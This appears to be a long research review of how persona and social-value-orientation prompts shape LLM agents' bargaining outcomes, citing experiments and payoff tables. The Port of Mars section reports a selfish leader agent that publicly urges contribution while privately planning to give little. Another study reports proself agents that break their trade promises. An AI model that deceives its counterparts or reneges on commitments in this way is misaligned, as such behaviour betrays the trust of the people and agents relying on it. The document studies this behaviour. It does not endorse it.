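GPT-4o's results are strong evidence that insults are not why disagreeable negotiators fail to reach agreement. Keluskar and colleagues counted hostile language in the software tasks. The disagreeable persona raised it from 12% to 43% of message segments for Claude and from 0% to 35% for Grok-3. GPT-4o's messages contained none with or without the persona, but its agreement rate in bargaining still fell to 1% with the disagreeable persona.

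The hostility count comes from a different task, but the bargaining messages in the paper suggest that GPT-4o was no ruder when bargaining. In one ordinary exchange, a disagreeable GPT-4o seller welcomes the buyer, praises the remote control and asks for what it calls a competitive price of $50. The disagreeable buyer replies that this is quite steep when cheaper options are available.

A rude seller can also close deals, and on better terms than a neutral one. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* tested GPT-5.4, at its high reasoning setting, as a buyer facing sellers with different personas. In the deals it made, GPT-5.4 captured an average of 44% of the bargaining zone with a neutral seller, but only 14% with one that used threats and harsh language.

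The deal rate hardly changed. It was 92% with the neutral seller and about 91% with the insulting seller. The second figure comes from dividing the buyer's average reward (0.126) by the share it captured per deal (0.139), which gives the deal rate when there are no penalties for breaking the rules.

So the hostile seller got a better price and about as many deals. The figures don't show whether the seller made smaller concessions or the buyer gave in sooner. Hostile language isn't specific to disagreeable personas. In the bargaining games of *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games* (2024), low conscientiousness and high neuroticism contributed to toxic language.

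The evidence that personas change offers is also fairly good. It includes the gap in refund concessions and the disagreeable DeepSeek and Grok agents that stuck to their opening prices. The evidence that personas change the decision to accept is less direct. Pairs of disagreeable agents clearly reach far fewer deals, but none of these experiments held the offers constant, so some or all of the drop could come from offers that stayed too far apart.

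### Is a persona just an order?

Keluskar and colleagues' disagreeable prompt includes the words "very uncooperative" and "very selfish". A model that then fails to cooperate may only be following the prompt, in which case the experiment measures instruction-following and provides little evidence about personality. The same applies to *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, which uses "cooperative" as one of the adjectives for an agreeable agent.

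The never-accept control rules out one version of this objection, since disagreeable agents don't behave like agents ordered to refuse. But the persona may still act as a softer order, such as "drive a very hard bargain", which could easily produce a lot of movement and very few deals.

The condition with politer words is a better test because its prompt contains no insults and no instruction to be uncooperative: "You are direct, candid, independent-minded, skeptical of consensus, and prefer efficiency over diplomacy." Agreement still fell in all three models, and the drop was 58% to 68% as large as with the original adjectives. For GPT-4o, agreement fell from 37% to 16%, compared with 1% under the original adjectives. So the harsh adjectives explain a good part of the effect, though probably not all of it.

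The politer prompt doesn't fully separate manner from instructions about agreement, because a model could read "skeptical of consensus" as advice not to agree. But a preference for efficiency should make quick deals more likely, and there were fewer. A stricter version would drop every phrase about agreement and describe only the agent's manner, for example as blunt and reserved.

Nobody in these experiments ran the equivalent test on agreeable personas. GPT-4o's rise from 37% to 71% followed a prompt that described the agent as very cooperative, and the word "cooperative" alone might account for it. In the one-page study by Jiang and Akçakır, an explicit instruction to cooperate made a large difference and an agreeable personality made very little, which supports this explanation.

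*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) draws on much more data and reports that agents with warmer prompts reached deals more often, both in simple sales and in negotiations over several issues. The data come from a competition in which 253 people could write instructions for negotiating agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. The agents played each other in about 120,000 negotiations, and another model scored each prompt for warmth from 0 to 100. The result doesn't show that warmth itself caused the extra deals, because the competitors chose their own wording and someone who writes a warm prompt may also tell the agent to compromise.

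The difference between playing a character and following an order may not matter to someone who only wants more deals. But as an order, "very selfish" doesn't specify a price, a rate of concession or a point at which to stop, and the models filled in these details differently. GPT-4o kept revising its offers and almost never reached a deal, while DeepSeek often refused to make any concession. The freight personas avoid that uncertainty by putting the numbers in the prompt, which is safer for anyone who already knows what terms they would accept.

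## Does a cooperative persona cost the agent that carries it?

Keluskar and colleagues always paired agents that shared a persona, but in practice the two agents' personas usually differ, because each side writes its own prompt.

An agent with a cooperative persona tends to get a worse price in each deal, but it can also close deals that would otherwise fail. The net effect on its earnings depends on how many deals were at risk. In a price game where nearly every round ended in a sale, cooperative agents earned less. In two other settings, where roughly a third of negotiations failed, agreeable or warm agents earned more on average, despite getting worse terms in many of their deals.

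### A price game where almost every round ends in a sale

*How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, published in November 2025, simulates bargaining between a seller whose item cost 40 units of play money and a buyer who will pay up to 60. They have ten turns to agree on a price. The seller wins if the price is above 50, and the buyer wins if it is below. A price of exactly 50 or a failure to agree is a draw. Winning therefore means getting more than half of the bargaining zone, so a seller who settles for 49 loses despite making a profit of 9.

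Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, played 1,737 rounds. Newer models have since replaced all six. Each of the six characters, and the control agent with no persona, took each role in about a seventh of the rounds. Each gain below is the difference between the average price and the agent's own limit, out of a possible 20.

| Persona | Wins as seller | Average gain as seller | Wins as buyer | Average gain as buyer |
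|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 65% | 16.0 | 63% | 13.6 |
| Cunning | 64% | 15.1 | 62% | 13.0 |
| Selfish | 51% | 11.6 | 55% | 11.0 |
| Desperate | 44% | 7.5 | 61% | 13.3 |
| None | 33% | 7.5 | 48% | 9.0 |
| Cooperative | 16% | 3.9 | 42% | 7.6 |
| Altruistic | 15% | 3.6 | 44% | 7.7 |

Competitive sellers got an average price of about 56, while cooperative and altruistic sellers got about 44. Compared with having no persona, a cooperative persona reduced a seller's gain by about half and a buyer's by about a sixth. Cooperative buyers had a win rate of 42% and altruistic buyers 44%, compared with 48% for the control. Each figure comes from about 250 rounds, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Altruistic buyers won as often as they did mainly because buyers did well in this game whatever their persona.

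The pairings follow the same pattern. When a competitive or cunning seller met a cooperative or altruistic buyer, the seller won very often and at a high price. The price dropped sharply when the personas were swapped.

Competitive personas led to almost no additional lost deals. Only 5.5% of all rounds ended in a draw, so at least 94% ended in a sale, and competitive sellers had fewer draws (4%) than sellers with no persona (9%). By contrast, Keluskar and colleagues' disagreeable pairs almost never reached agreement. This kind of competitive persona describes someone who wants a good price and so still wants to sell, while "very uncooperative" gives the agent less reason to close a deal.

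The average prices count each draw as a sale at 50, so a failed negotiation may appear in them as an even split, but draws are too rare for this to change any average gain by more than 1. A more serious problem is that some agents sold at a loss. Gemini 1.5 Flash won only 5% of its rounds as a seller, and the published averages imply that its price in the rounds it lost was below 39 on average, less than the item cost. Some of the loss that seems to come from kindness may instead come from using a weak negotiator.

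The choice of model mattered at least as much as the persona. Sellers' average prices ranged from 40 to 55 across the six models and from 44 to 56 across the personas. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), which covers more than 5,000 games and over 30 models, also reports differences between models. More capable agents increase the joint gain, but they also extract more from weaker counterparts. Using a stronger model doesn't necessarily reduce the effect of a persona, though. In the price game, the estimated effect of personas on price was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model with the highest win rate in both roles, and smallest for GPT-4 Turbo, which won 8% of its rounds as a seller. That estimate covers all the personas together, so it doesn't show how much the cooperative persona alone cost the agent on each model.

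### Begging and insults in 2024

Interest in aggressive personas goes back to an earlier test of the same price game in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024). The paper introduced a platform called NegotiationArena and had GPT-4 play against itself, giving only the second player a persona. One persona told the agent to fake desperation and beg, and another told it to be cunning and insult its opponent. Each pairing played 80 games.

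Feigned desperation raised payoffs by 20% against the standard GPT-4. The cunning persona also did well, but its win rate in one game is misleading. When two players divided $100 over several rounds, the cunning agent won 82% of the games that had a winner, while an agent with no persona almost never got more than half. But the cunning agent's average payoff was about $49, much the same as with no persona, because it got nothing when insults or delay prevented a deal. The win rate excludes those games.

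These results come from one model from late 2023, so they are weak evidence of how current models respond to begging. The later price game reproduced only part of the finding. Desperate buyers did much better than buyers with no persona, but desperate sellers gained the same on average as sellers with no persona.

### Dividing $100 before a deadline

A cooperative persona looks better when hard bargaining regularly ends without a deal. *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games* tested this in 2024 with GPT-4 Turbo and ten personalities, each set high or low on one of the Big Five traits. Every personality played every other, and itself, in both positions. The two agents took turns making offers, and both got nothing if they had not agreed after six rounds.

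In 1,000 of the games they divided $100. In another 500 they divided ten apples, ten bananas and ten crepes. The first player valued each apple at $1, each banana at $2 and each crepe at $3, and the second player had the reverse values. An even split of everything gives each player $30. If each takes all of the good it values most and they split the bananas, each gets $40. So in the second game, the players can gain more from cooperating than just avoiding failure.

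Agents reached a deal in 64.3% of the $100 games and 89.0% of the games with three goods. In both types of game, the personalities that failed to reach a deal least often had the highest average payoffs, and agreeable agents did best overall. But in the $100 games that ended in a deal, agents low in agreeableness or openness got the most, and they also failed to reach a deal most often.

Agreeable agents were the easiest to exploit. In games that ended in a deal, disagreeable agents took an average of $67 against them when making the first offer and $59 when responding first. Agreeable agents didn't earn more than any personality they faced, but they earned the most across the whole tournament because they still got some money from opponents who left other agents with nothing.

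The head-to-head averages come from only ten $100 games for each pairing and order of play, minus any that failed, so the $67 figure could easily have been several dollars higher or lower in a second run.

With three goods, the advantage of being disagreeable mostly disappeared. Highly agreeable agents had nearly the same average payoff per deal as disagreeable ones, and their best results were close to the efficient trades in which each side keeps what it values most. An accommodating persona lowers an agent's payoff much less when the agent can give up something it values little, as when the first player gives up apples in return for crepes.

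Failure was common partly because agents turned down poor final offers. Of the 130 games with three goods that reached the last round, only 66 ended in a deal, so a hard bargainer who waits for the deadline in this game has about an even chance of getting nothing. In theory, the player who makes the last offer can keep nearly everything, because the other player should prefer any positive amount to nothing.

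### Warm prompts in an open competition

The experiments described so far used personas that researchers wrote. In the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, people wrote their own prompts and tried to win. Including the preliminary round, 278 entrants submitted 451 agents, which held 180,098 negotiations. About 116,000 of these took place in the final round, where every agent negotiated with every other over an employment contract, a rental contract and the sale of a used chair.

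The organisers told entrants that they would judge each agent on how much value it claimed for itself, how much it created jointly with its counterpart, the impression it left on the counterpart and the number of turns it took. An agent that failed to reach a deal scored zero in the sale and 500 of a possible 3,500 points in the contracts. Agents in the final round reached a deal in only 63% to 69% of negotiations, depending on the task, so an agent could gain a lot by failing less often.

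GPT-4.5 scored the prompts for dominance as well as warmth. Warmth meant being friendly, sympathetic and understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant being assertive and firm and arguing for one's own interests. A prompt could score high on both. One of the organisers rated a random fifth of the prompts by hand, and the two sets of ratings agreed well (0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect agreement).

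They then fitted the equation

outcome = β₀ + β₁ · warmth + β₂ · dominance + error,

where β₁ shows how the outcome differs between warmer and colder prompts of equal dominance, and β₂ does the same for dominance. For deals, which either happen or don't, they used the version of this equation that predicts a probability.

Warmer prompts were associated with higher deal rates. When failed negotiations were counted, they were also associated with more value claimed in the sales and more points in the contracts. Among contract negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warmer prompts were associated with fewer points. Agents with more dominant prompts claimed more value in the sales and got better terms in the deals they reached. The organisers also describe dominant agents as more prone to failure, but this is less certain because they report a significant effect of dominance only on claiming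 value.

A warm agent can get worse deals than a colder one and still earn more on average, because it reaches agreement more often. In an invented example, both agents get 500 points whenever a contract negotiation fails. The warm agent agrees 75% of the time and earns 2,300 points per deal, so it averages 1,850 points per negotiation. The colder agent earns 2,500 points per deal but agrees only 60% of the time, so it averages 1,700.

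The counterparts, which were also agents, reported more satisfaction with warm agents on a questionnaire designed for people. In a separate check on 228 sets of ratings, a model's answers correlated moderately (0.58) with those of the human negotiators it was standing in for.

All of these results are correlations across entrants' prompts. The round-robin design rules out lucky matchups, since every agent faced the same field, but the only information the equation includes about a prompt is its two scores. One of the agents that claimed the most value did so by tricking opponents into revealing private information, a tactic that neither scale measures.

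The scales are also a problem. The definition of warmth given to GPT-4.5 included advice on raising the counterpart's satisfaction, so a link between warmth and satisfaction is partly built in. The definition of dominance included setting a strong opening offer and using one's alternatives, which is bargaining technique as much as attitude. A better test would be to add or remove a few friendly sentences in the same prompts and rerun the negotiations.

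A prompt can also ask for friendliness without generosity. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an entry called "Therapist 2.0", whose prompt said that it was a therapist and that its main goal was to build rapport, but also told it to use what it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal. It reached deals, claimed a good share of the value and left its counterparts satisfied. "The Art of the Deal", whose prompt asked for ruthless tactics and no concern for fairness, struggled to claim value because other agents kept walking away. Two entries out of 451 are weak evidence, but they suggest that a cooperative agent loses value by giving way on price, and that it may not lose any by being polite.

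### When cooperation is stable

Cooperative agents lost in the price game and did well in the other two settings, largely because the agents they met behaved differently. Game theorists study this with empirical meta-game analysis, which treats the choice of agent as a move in a larger game. The analyst runs every agent against every other, puts the average payoffs in a table and looks for an equilibrium, which is a choice, or a mix of choices, from which nobody would gain by switching. A player's regret is the amount it could gain by switching.

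Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues applied this to nine language-model variants, reinforcement-learning agents and simple rule-based agents in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, presented at a 2025 workshop. The agents divided items that each agent valued differently. Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, had the best combination of total gain and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid strategy called "Tough" exposed weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. An agent that looks fine among accommodating partners can do badly once a single stubborn one joins, and a simple average over partners would hide this.

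The same method works on prompts. The table below uses the $100 games from 2024 and shows the row agent's average payoff over both orders of play. In deals between a disagreeable agent and an agreeable one, the disagreeable agent got $63 and the agreeable agent got $37. The published results don't give the share of these mixed games that ended in a deal, so it appears as p in the table. Disagreeable agents reached no deals with each other. The payoff of $50 each for two agreeable agents is based on the assumption that they always reach a deal.

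| | Against an agreeable agent | Against a disagreeable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable agent | $50 | $37 × p |
| Disagreeable agent | $63 × p | $0 |

If everyone uses an agreeable prompt, one person gains by switching to a disagreeable one only if 63p is more than 50, which means that mixed pairs must agree more than about 79% of the time. If they agree 70% of the time, the disagreeable agent averages $44, less than the $50 it would have earned by staying agreeable. Cooperation is then stable, even though the agreeable agent gets the smaller share of every mixed deal.

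If mixed pairs agree 90% of the time, a disagreeable prompt earns about $57 against agreeable agents, so people have a reason to switch to it. They don't all switch, because disagreeable agents earn nothing from each other. The two prompts earn the same average, about $47, when about 83% of the population is agreeable. A population of only disagreeable agents is never stable at these payoffs, since anyone who became agreeable would go from earning nothing to earning $37 × p, where p is the share of mixed pairs that agree.

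The result is different in the price game with limits of 40 and 60, because competitive agents can reach deals with each other. Competitive sellers had only nine draws. Even if all nine were against competitive buyers, about three quarters of those pairs reached a deal, assuming the pairings were evenly spread. A competitive agent would then gain at least 7.4 against another competitive agent, averaged over both roles. Cooperative agents averaged 5.7 against all opponents, and presumably less against competitive ones. So a competitive prompt is the better choice whichever prompt the other side uses, and a cooperative population would not last.

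The harm from that would be small, though. Whenever a round ends in a sale within the zone, the two sides split a total of 20, so a competitive persona only moves money between them. If everyone adopts one, nobody gains an advantage, and the total falls only by what the few failed deals would have produced.

The 157 people who entered both rounds of the competition wrote prompts that were, on average, less warm and more dominant after they saw their first results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that competitive pressure was the reason. If warmth does improve an agent's results, many of these entrants changed their prompts for the worse. Deal rates were also lower in the final round, at 68% for the chair against 75% for a table in the preliminary round, but the items and some of the entrants had changed too.

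p also depends on what each side can get elsewhere. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, reports a caveat from Jared Curhan, one of the competition's organisers, that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side will keep negotiating even if treated badly. In the table, this moves p towards 1 and makes the disagreeable prompt more profitable.

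A cooperative agent can push p the other way by refusing bad offers. If its refusals cut the agreement rate in mixed pairs from 90% to 70%, its own average in those games falls from about $33 to $26. The disagreeable agent's average falls from $57 to $44, below the $50 it would get by cooperating. The refusals cost the cooperative agent's owner about $7 per mixed game, which the owner recovers only if the people writing the other prompts notice and change them.

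## Can a stated social value orientation steer an agent?

A social value orientation (SVO) is an angle that specifies how much an agent values the other side's payoff relative to its own, which makes it more precise than a word such as "cooperative". An agent at 0° ignores the other side's payoff, and one at 45° values both payoffs equally.

Stating a social value orientation in the prompt changes how models behave. Models given more prosocial orientations generally keep a growing pot going for longer and contribute more to shared upkeep. However, the number used to express the orientation gives only rough control, because models differ widely in how they respond to it and the prompts usually contain more than the number.

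### How psychologists measure the angle

The standard test of social value orientation is the slider task, which Ryan Murphy, Kurt Ackermann and Michel Handgraaf published in 2011. A person divides points with a stranger six times, each time choosing one of nine options. In the first item, the options run from 100 points for the person and 50 for the stranger to the reverse, with 75 each in the middle. In the fifth, the person always gets 85 points and the stranger gets between 15 and 85, so the person can be generous without giving up any points.

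The ends of all six sliders come from the same four divisions: (100, 50), (85, 85), (50, 100) and (85, 15), with one's own points first. Each slider joins two of them, and there are exactly six ways to choose two from four. All four lie about 50 points from (50, 50), roughly on a circle around it. A person's average choice lies in some direction from that centre, and the SVO is the angle of that direction:

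SVO = arctan((mean other − 50) / (mean self − 50)).

Suppose someone always picks the largest combined total, and picks 75 each in the first item, where the totals are nearly equal. Their choices average 80 for themselves and 80 for the stranger, so their SVO is arctan(30/30), or 45°. Someone who always takes the most for themselves, and picks the middle option in the fifth item, averages 92.5 for themselves and 50 for the stranger, so their SVO is arctan(0/42.5), or 0°.

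| Category | Range | A pure example | Its angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | Above 57.15° | Always gives the stranger the most | 61.39° |
| Prosocial (or cooperative) | 22.45° to 57.15° | Maximises the combined total | 45° |
| Individualistic | −12.04° to 22.45° | Maximises own points | 0° |
| Competitive | Below −12.04° | Maximises own lead over the stranger | −16.26° |

The boundaries are midpoints between the scores of neighbouring types. For example, the boundary at −12.04° is halfway between −7.82°, the score of a self-interested person who gives the stranger only 15 in the fifth item, and −16.26°, the score of a pure competitor.

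### Before the angles

Phelps and Russell (2023), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, tested four dispositions that closely match these categories. They wrote three verbal descriptions of each disposition, none of which mentioned payoffs. For example, one altruistic agent was a selfless philanthropist, and one competitive agent was a ruthless equities trader. They used three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has since replaced.

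The agents played six rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Mutual cooperation paid each player $5, and mutual defection paid each $3. If only one player defected, the defector got $7 and the other got nothing. The agents also played the dictator game.

| Disposition in the prompt | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Share given away in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
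| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| Neutral or none | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |

This is the order SVO would predict, although the difference between altruistic and cooperative agents in the dictator game could be due to chance. The prompts had a bigger effect in the dictator game, which is little more than a single slider item. In a repeated game, even a selfish player may have a reason to cooperate, and the partner's moves also matter. Cooperative agents cooperated more with partners that opened by cooperating. But they treated a partner that always defected much like one that defected first and then copied their moves, even though the second would have cooperated if they had.

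With the November 2023 version of the model, altruistic agents cooperated at least 75% of the time whatever their partner did. An agent's owner might not want that, because the partner could defect every round and collect $7 most of the time.

### What an angle implies in the centipede game

A social value orientation (SVO) given as an angle allows more precise predictions than a disposition described in words. Taken literally, an angle θ means that one point for the other player is worth w = tan θ of the agent's own points, so w is 0 at 0° and 1 at 45°.

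In the centipede game described earlier, stopping at step n gives the player who moves 30n points and the other player 10n. If the player passes and the partner stops straight afterwards, the player gets 10(n + 1) and the partner 30(n + 1). Passing is still the better choice when

10(n + 1) + 30(n + 1)w > 30n + 10nw,

which simplifies to w > (2n − 1)/(2n + 3). The required weight rises from 0.2 at step one to 0.69 at step five, or from about 11° to 35°. So a player at 45° should pass at each of the first five steps, even when certain that the partner will stop next. A player at 0° should pass only in the hope that the partner will pass too.

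The best choice at the sixth step depends on how the game ends. In the "fair-end" game, passing at this step gives both players 140, and a player with a social value orientation above about 27° should prefer this to taking 180 and leaving 60. In the "zero-end" game, passing leaves both with nothing, so prosocial and selfish players both have reason to stop.

### How people play it

In *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), 164 people played the zero-end game and 162 played the fair-end game, each for two rounds, after everyone had done the slider task.

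In the zero-end game, the chance of stopping at a given step, among those who reached it, rose by about 12 percentage points per step, while in the fair-end game it stayed near 20%. Many pairs therefore either stopped very early or went all the way to the even split. The share stopping at the first step fell from 30% in round one to 15% in round two.

People with higher SVO scores tended to stop later, but the link was weak. Pairs with no prosocial player finished at step 2.92 on average, and pairs with two finished at step 3.43, counting the final outcome as step seven. Scores on a test of careful reasoning didn't significantly predict when people stopped.

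The slider score also isn't a fixed weight that people apply in every game. Saponara and colleagues fitted a model in which players give some weight to the other player's payoff and sometimes choose at random. The best-fitting weight was 0.1 in the zero-end game and 0.4 in the fair-end game, although the participants came from the same pool.

### Giving models the profiles of real people

The same group, Saponara and colleagues, published its test on language models in October 2026. They used GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-4-31B and two sizes of Qwen3.5, all with reasoning turned off. They asked each model what it would do at each of the six steps if everyone had passed until then, and recorded the probability it gave to stopping. The models did not play each other.

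They first did this with no orientation in the prompt. GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemma-4-31B and the smaller Qwen model stopped almost every time at most steps. GPT-5.1 always passed in the fair-end game, but GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, always stopped from the third step onwards. Saponara and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have been correcting for sycophancy, though they didn't test this. Anyone who relied on GPT-5.1 to cooperate by default would have lost that cooperation by upgrading to GPT-5.4.

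They then repeated the questions with each of 56 slider profiles from the human experiment, and weighted the answers by how common each profile was among people. To score a model, they took the difference between its probability of stopping and the human one at each step and averaged the six differences. Adding the profiles reduced this error by 36% on average in the fair-end game, from 0.46 to 0.28, and by 25% in the zero-end game, from 0.32 to 0.24. (The percentages are averages of each model's own reduction, so they don't exactly match the change in the average error.)

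Part of this improvement may come from mixing alone. If a model always stops and people stop 20% of the time, the error is 0.8, and almost any prompt that makes the model waver will reduce it. But the profiles also moved the models in the right direction. At each step, Saponara and colleagues fitted the curve

P(stop) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁ · SVO)),

where a negative β₁ means that a higher SVO makes stopping less likely. At the third step of the fair-end game, for example, β₀ is 1.243 and β₁ is −0.0506. The table applies the published coefficients to an individualist at 0° and a prosocial agent at 45°, with all eight models pooled.

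| Step | Zero-end, 0° | Zero-end, 45° | Fair-end, 0° | Fair-end, 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 12% | 31% | 10% |
| 2 | 61% | 32% | 60% | 18% |
| 3 | 79% | 43% | 78% | 26% |
| 4 | 66% | 56% | 58% | 35% |
| 5 | 87% | 73% | 81% | 35% |
| 6 | 90% | 93% | 59% | 28% |

Higher SVO lowers the chance of stopping at every step except the last step of the zero-end game, where stopping is better for both players. So the models weren't simply treating "prosocial" as an instruction to pass. Their behavior was still far from the literal calculation, under which an agent at 45° would never stop at steps one to five.

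The fitted curves also imply a stronger link between SVO and stopping than people showed. In the human sample, 8° was a common score among individualists, and 35° and 37° were the most common scores overall. The curves predict that two agents at 36° would finish later than two agents at 8°, by about 0.6 steps in the zero-end game and 1.2 in the fair-end game. The gap between human pairs was half a step. This comparison is rough, but an exaggerated effect would be unsurprising, because the people were not told to act in line with their slider choices.

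### Where the steering is weak

In the zero-end game, an agent that flips a coin at every step matched people better than six of the eight models (all but Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4 Mini), even after those models had received the human profiles. The coin does well here because people's chance of stopping rose steadily with each step. If that chance passed 50% about halfway through the game, the coin would be off by only about 0.18 on average. In the fair-end game, where people stopped about 20% of the time, the coin is off by about 0.3, and five of the eight models did better.

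GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B also had trouble with the rules. Each had less than a 23% chance of answering every question correctly on the comprehension test that the human players had taken, while most of the other models had more than a 97% chance. Yet GPT-5.4 Mini matched human play most closely in the fair-end game. Closely matching the overall human pattern is therefore poor evidence that a model has predicted the results of its choices.

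The pooled curves also mix two kinds of prompt. Half told the model that it was a participant, and the rest told it to predict what a participant with that profile would do. The first kind is the relevant one for steering an agent, because a model can predict that someone else will be generous without acting generously itself.

The prompt also combines four elements: the six choices, the resulting index, the name of the category and an instruction, given twice, that the model must act accordingly. The experiment can't separate their effects. The models may have used the detailed choices, or the word "individualistic" and the instruction to obey it might have been enough, in which case the index adds little to an ordinary persona prompt. Phelps and Russell's agents had a similar instruction, to make decisions consistent with their role. To separate the effects, a researcher could give a model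 an altruist's choices with the label "individualistic" and see which one it follows, or remove the instruction and see how much of the effect remains.

### Do models have an orientation of their own?

Saponara and colleagues tested whether a model's angle on the slider task predicts how it will bargain. They found no relationship, on average, between the models' slider scores and their default play in the centipede game.

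The scores weren't stable either. Reversing the order of the nine options, which changes none of the payoffs, lowered the average SVO. Scores for Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 Nano became more selfish, while GPT-5.4's became less selfish. GPT-5.4 also went from a self-interested score to a prosocial one when prompted to predict another person's choice instead of making its own.

A model can therefore act on an orientation stated in the prompt without having a stable one of its own, so a cooperative slider score doesn't justify leaving the instruction out.

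### A human match is a different goal from cooperation

Saponara and colleagues wanted to simulate people, including individualists. They scored agents on how closely their stopping rates matched those of people. A better match could mean less cooperation, as for GPT-5.1, which always passed in the fair-end game by default, or more, as for a model that always stops. Someone who only wants cooperative agents would give them all a prosocial profile rather than reproduce the human mix of orientations.

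The fitted curves also give an idea of who would gain from that. The table shows the row agent's payoff in the fair-end game, averaged over both roles, if two agents followed the curves.

| | Against an agent at 0° | Against an agent at 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Agent at 0° | 41 | 67 |
| Agent at 45° | 38 | 79 |

An agent with a prosocial prompt scores about 3 points less than one with an individualist prompt when its partner is an individualist, but about 12 points more when its partner is prosocial. On these figures, a prosocial prompt is worth using if more than roughly a fifth of the other agents have one too. The partner gains the most, since an individualist scores 67 against a prosocial agent and only 41 against another individualist.

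These payoffs are only illustrative, because the curves average eight very different models and no two agents played each other. The pattern arises because the pot grows with every pass, so two prosocial agents have more to divide. In the earlier price game, a concession only moved money between the two sides.

### Prosocial groups and broken promises

In *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory*, Wang, Zhang and Chen (2025) put three Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents in a small trading economy for ten rounds. Each round, every agent received 15 units of its own resource. A single unit was worth 1 point, a pair of different resources was worth 4 points, and a set of all three was worth 9, so the agents needed to trade to score well. They first negotiated, then each privately decided what to send, and they could break their promises.

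The agents in a group were either all "proself", which meant maximising their own gain, or all "prosocial", which meant seeking mutual benefit. These orientations were described in words, without a social value orientation angle. Proself agents more often sent less than they had promised, while prosocial agents mostly sent exactly what they had promised. Prosocial agents finished with resources worth 343.0 on average, compared with 300.3 for proself agents.

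Under the stated rules, an agent that never traded would finish with 195, and three agents that always swapped evenly would finish with 495 each. So the prosocial agents achieved about half of the possible gain from trade and the proself agents about a third.

That gap could still be due to chance. Wang and colleagues ran each experiment only five times, partly because a single run cost about $35. If each average covers 15 agents, a gap this large would appear about a quarter of the time even if the orientation made no difference, given how widely the results varied. The evidence on promises looks more convincing, but the paper shows it only as a plot, without a rate of broken promises. Both groups' prompt also listed strategic betrayal as an option, so proself agents may have been acting partly on that suggestion.

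### Who pays when orientations differ?

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, all the agents in a group had the same orientation, so prosocial agents never met selfish ones. Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) mixed orientations within groups in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, which used a game called Port of Mars. Five players run a settlement whose health starts at 100 and drops by 25 every round. Each player gets ten coins a round to spend on restoring the settlement's health, at one unit per coin, or on goals that earn points. If health reaches zero, everyone loses. Otherwise the player with the most points wins.

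All five players ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model that Google has since replaced. The prompt explained SVO, listed the category boundaries and gave each player an angle of −15°, 0°, 15°, 30° or 60°.

Keeping the port's health steady takes 5 coins per player per round, before any accidents. The −15° player paid about 3 coins per round and the 60° player about 7. The −15° player also took 60% of its chances to score points by damaging the port, compared with 20% for the 60° player. On average, the −15° player finished with 10 points and the 60° player with 4.

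The altruist's spending in effect funded the competitor's success. The port survived in 81% of games and failed when the high-SVO players spent less. In a separate set of games with angles from −30° to 60°, the groups did worse on port health and equality. They also often scored fewer points on average, probably because the port collapsed more often. A player with a low angle therefore benefits from it only while others pay for the port's upkeep.

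Selfish players could also persuade the others to contribute. Slumbers and colleagues made one player the leader and found that the port survived less often when the leader's angle was higher, meaning more prosocial. In their examples, a selfish leader (−15°) tells the group that the port's health comes first, then privately plans to contribute as little as possible. They offer this as one possible explanation for the pattern. They also suggest that a prosocial leader was already contributing nearly all it could, so it could add little more.

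The discussions are weak evidence about bargaining because a single call to the model wrote the whole conversation with all five orientations in view, so nobody had to persuade an independent agent. The private plans are more informative about how the number works. In one, the player notes that −15° makes it "Competitive" and then reasons from that word. This suggests that the model first turned the angle into a label, which the prompt's list of categories made easy. If it usually did so, players at 30° and 50° might behave alike, and the angle would give less precise control than its decimal places imply.

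Port of Mars gives a second sign that prompts exaggerate dispositions. In an earlier study with people, four cultural groups that differed in individualism spent similar amounts on the port, averaging from 47.5 to 52.5. When Slumbers and colleagues gave the model descriptions of the same four groups, average spending ranged from 13 to 34. The most communitarian agents spent far more than the most individualistic ones, but every group of agents spent less on average than the people had.

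## Do fairness instructions change offers and acceptances?

A fairness instruction gives an agent a reason to reject a bad offer, whereas an instruction to be kind, which covers only the other side's interests, does not.

In simple games about dividing money, fairness instructions seem to affect the agent that receives an offer more than the one that makes it. Many models offer about half by default, so the instruction has little to change. But a responder told to be fair often refuses to accept less than about half, even when the proposer is greedy.

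### A formula for disliking inequality

Economists often describe fairness with a model that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. If a player gets x and the other player gets y, the first player's satisfaction is

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0).

α measures how much the player minds each unit by which it is behind, and β how much it minds each unit by which it is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no larger than α. People therefore mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, and nobody would throw away money just to reduce their own lead.

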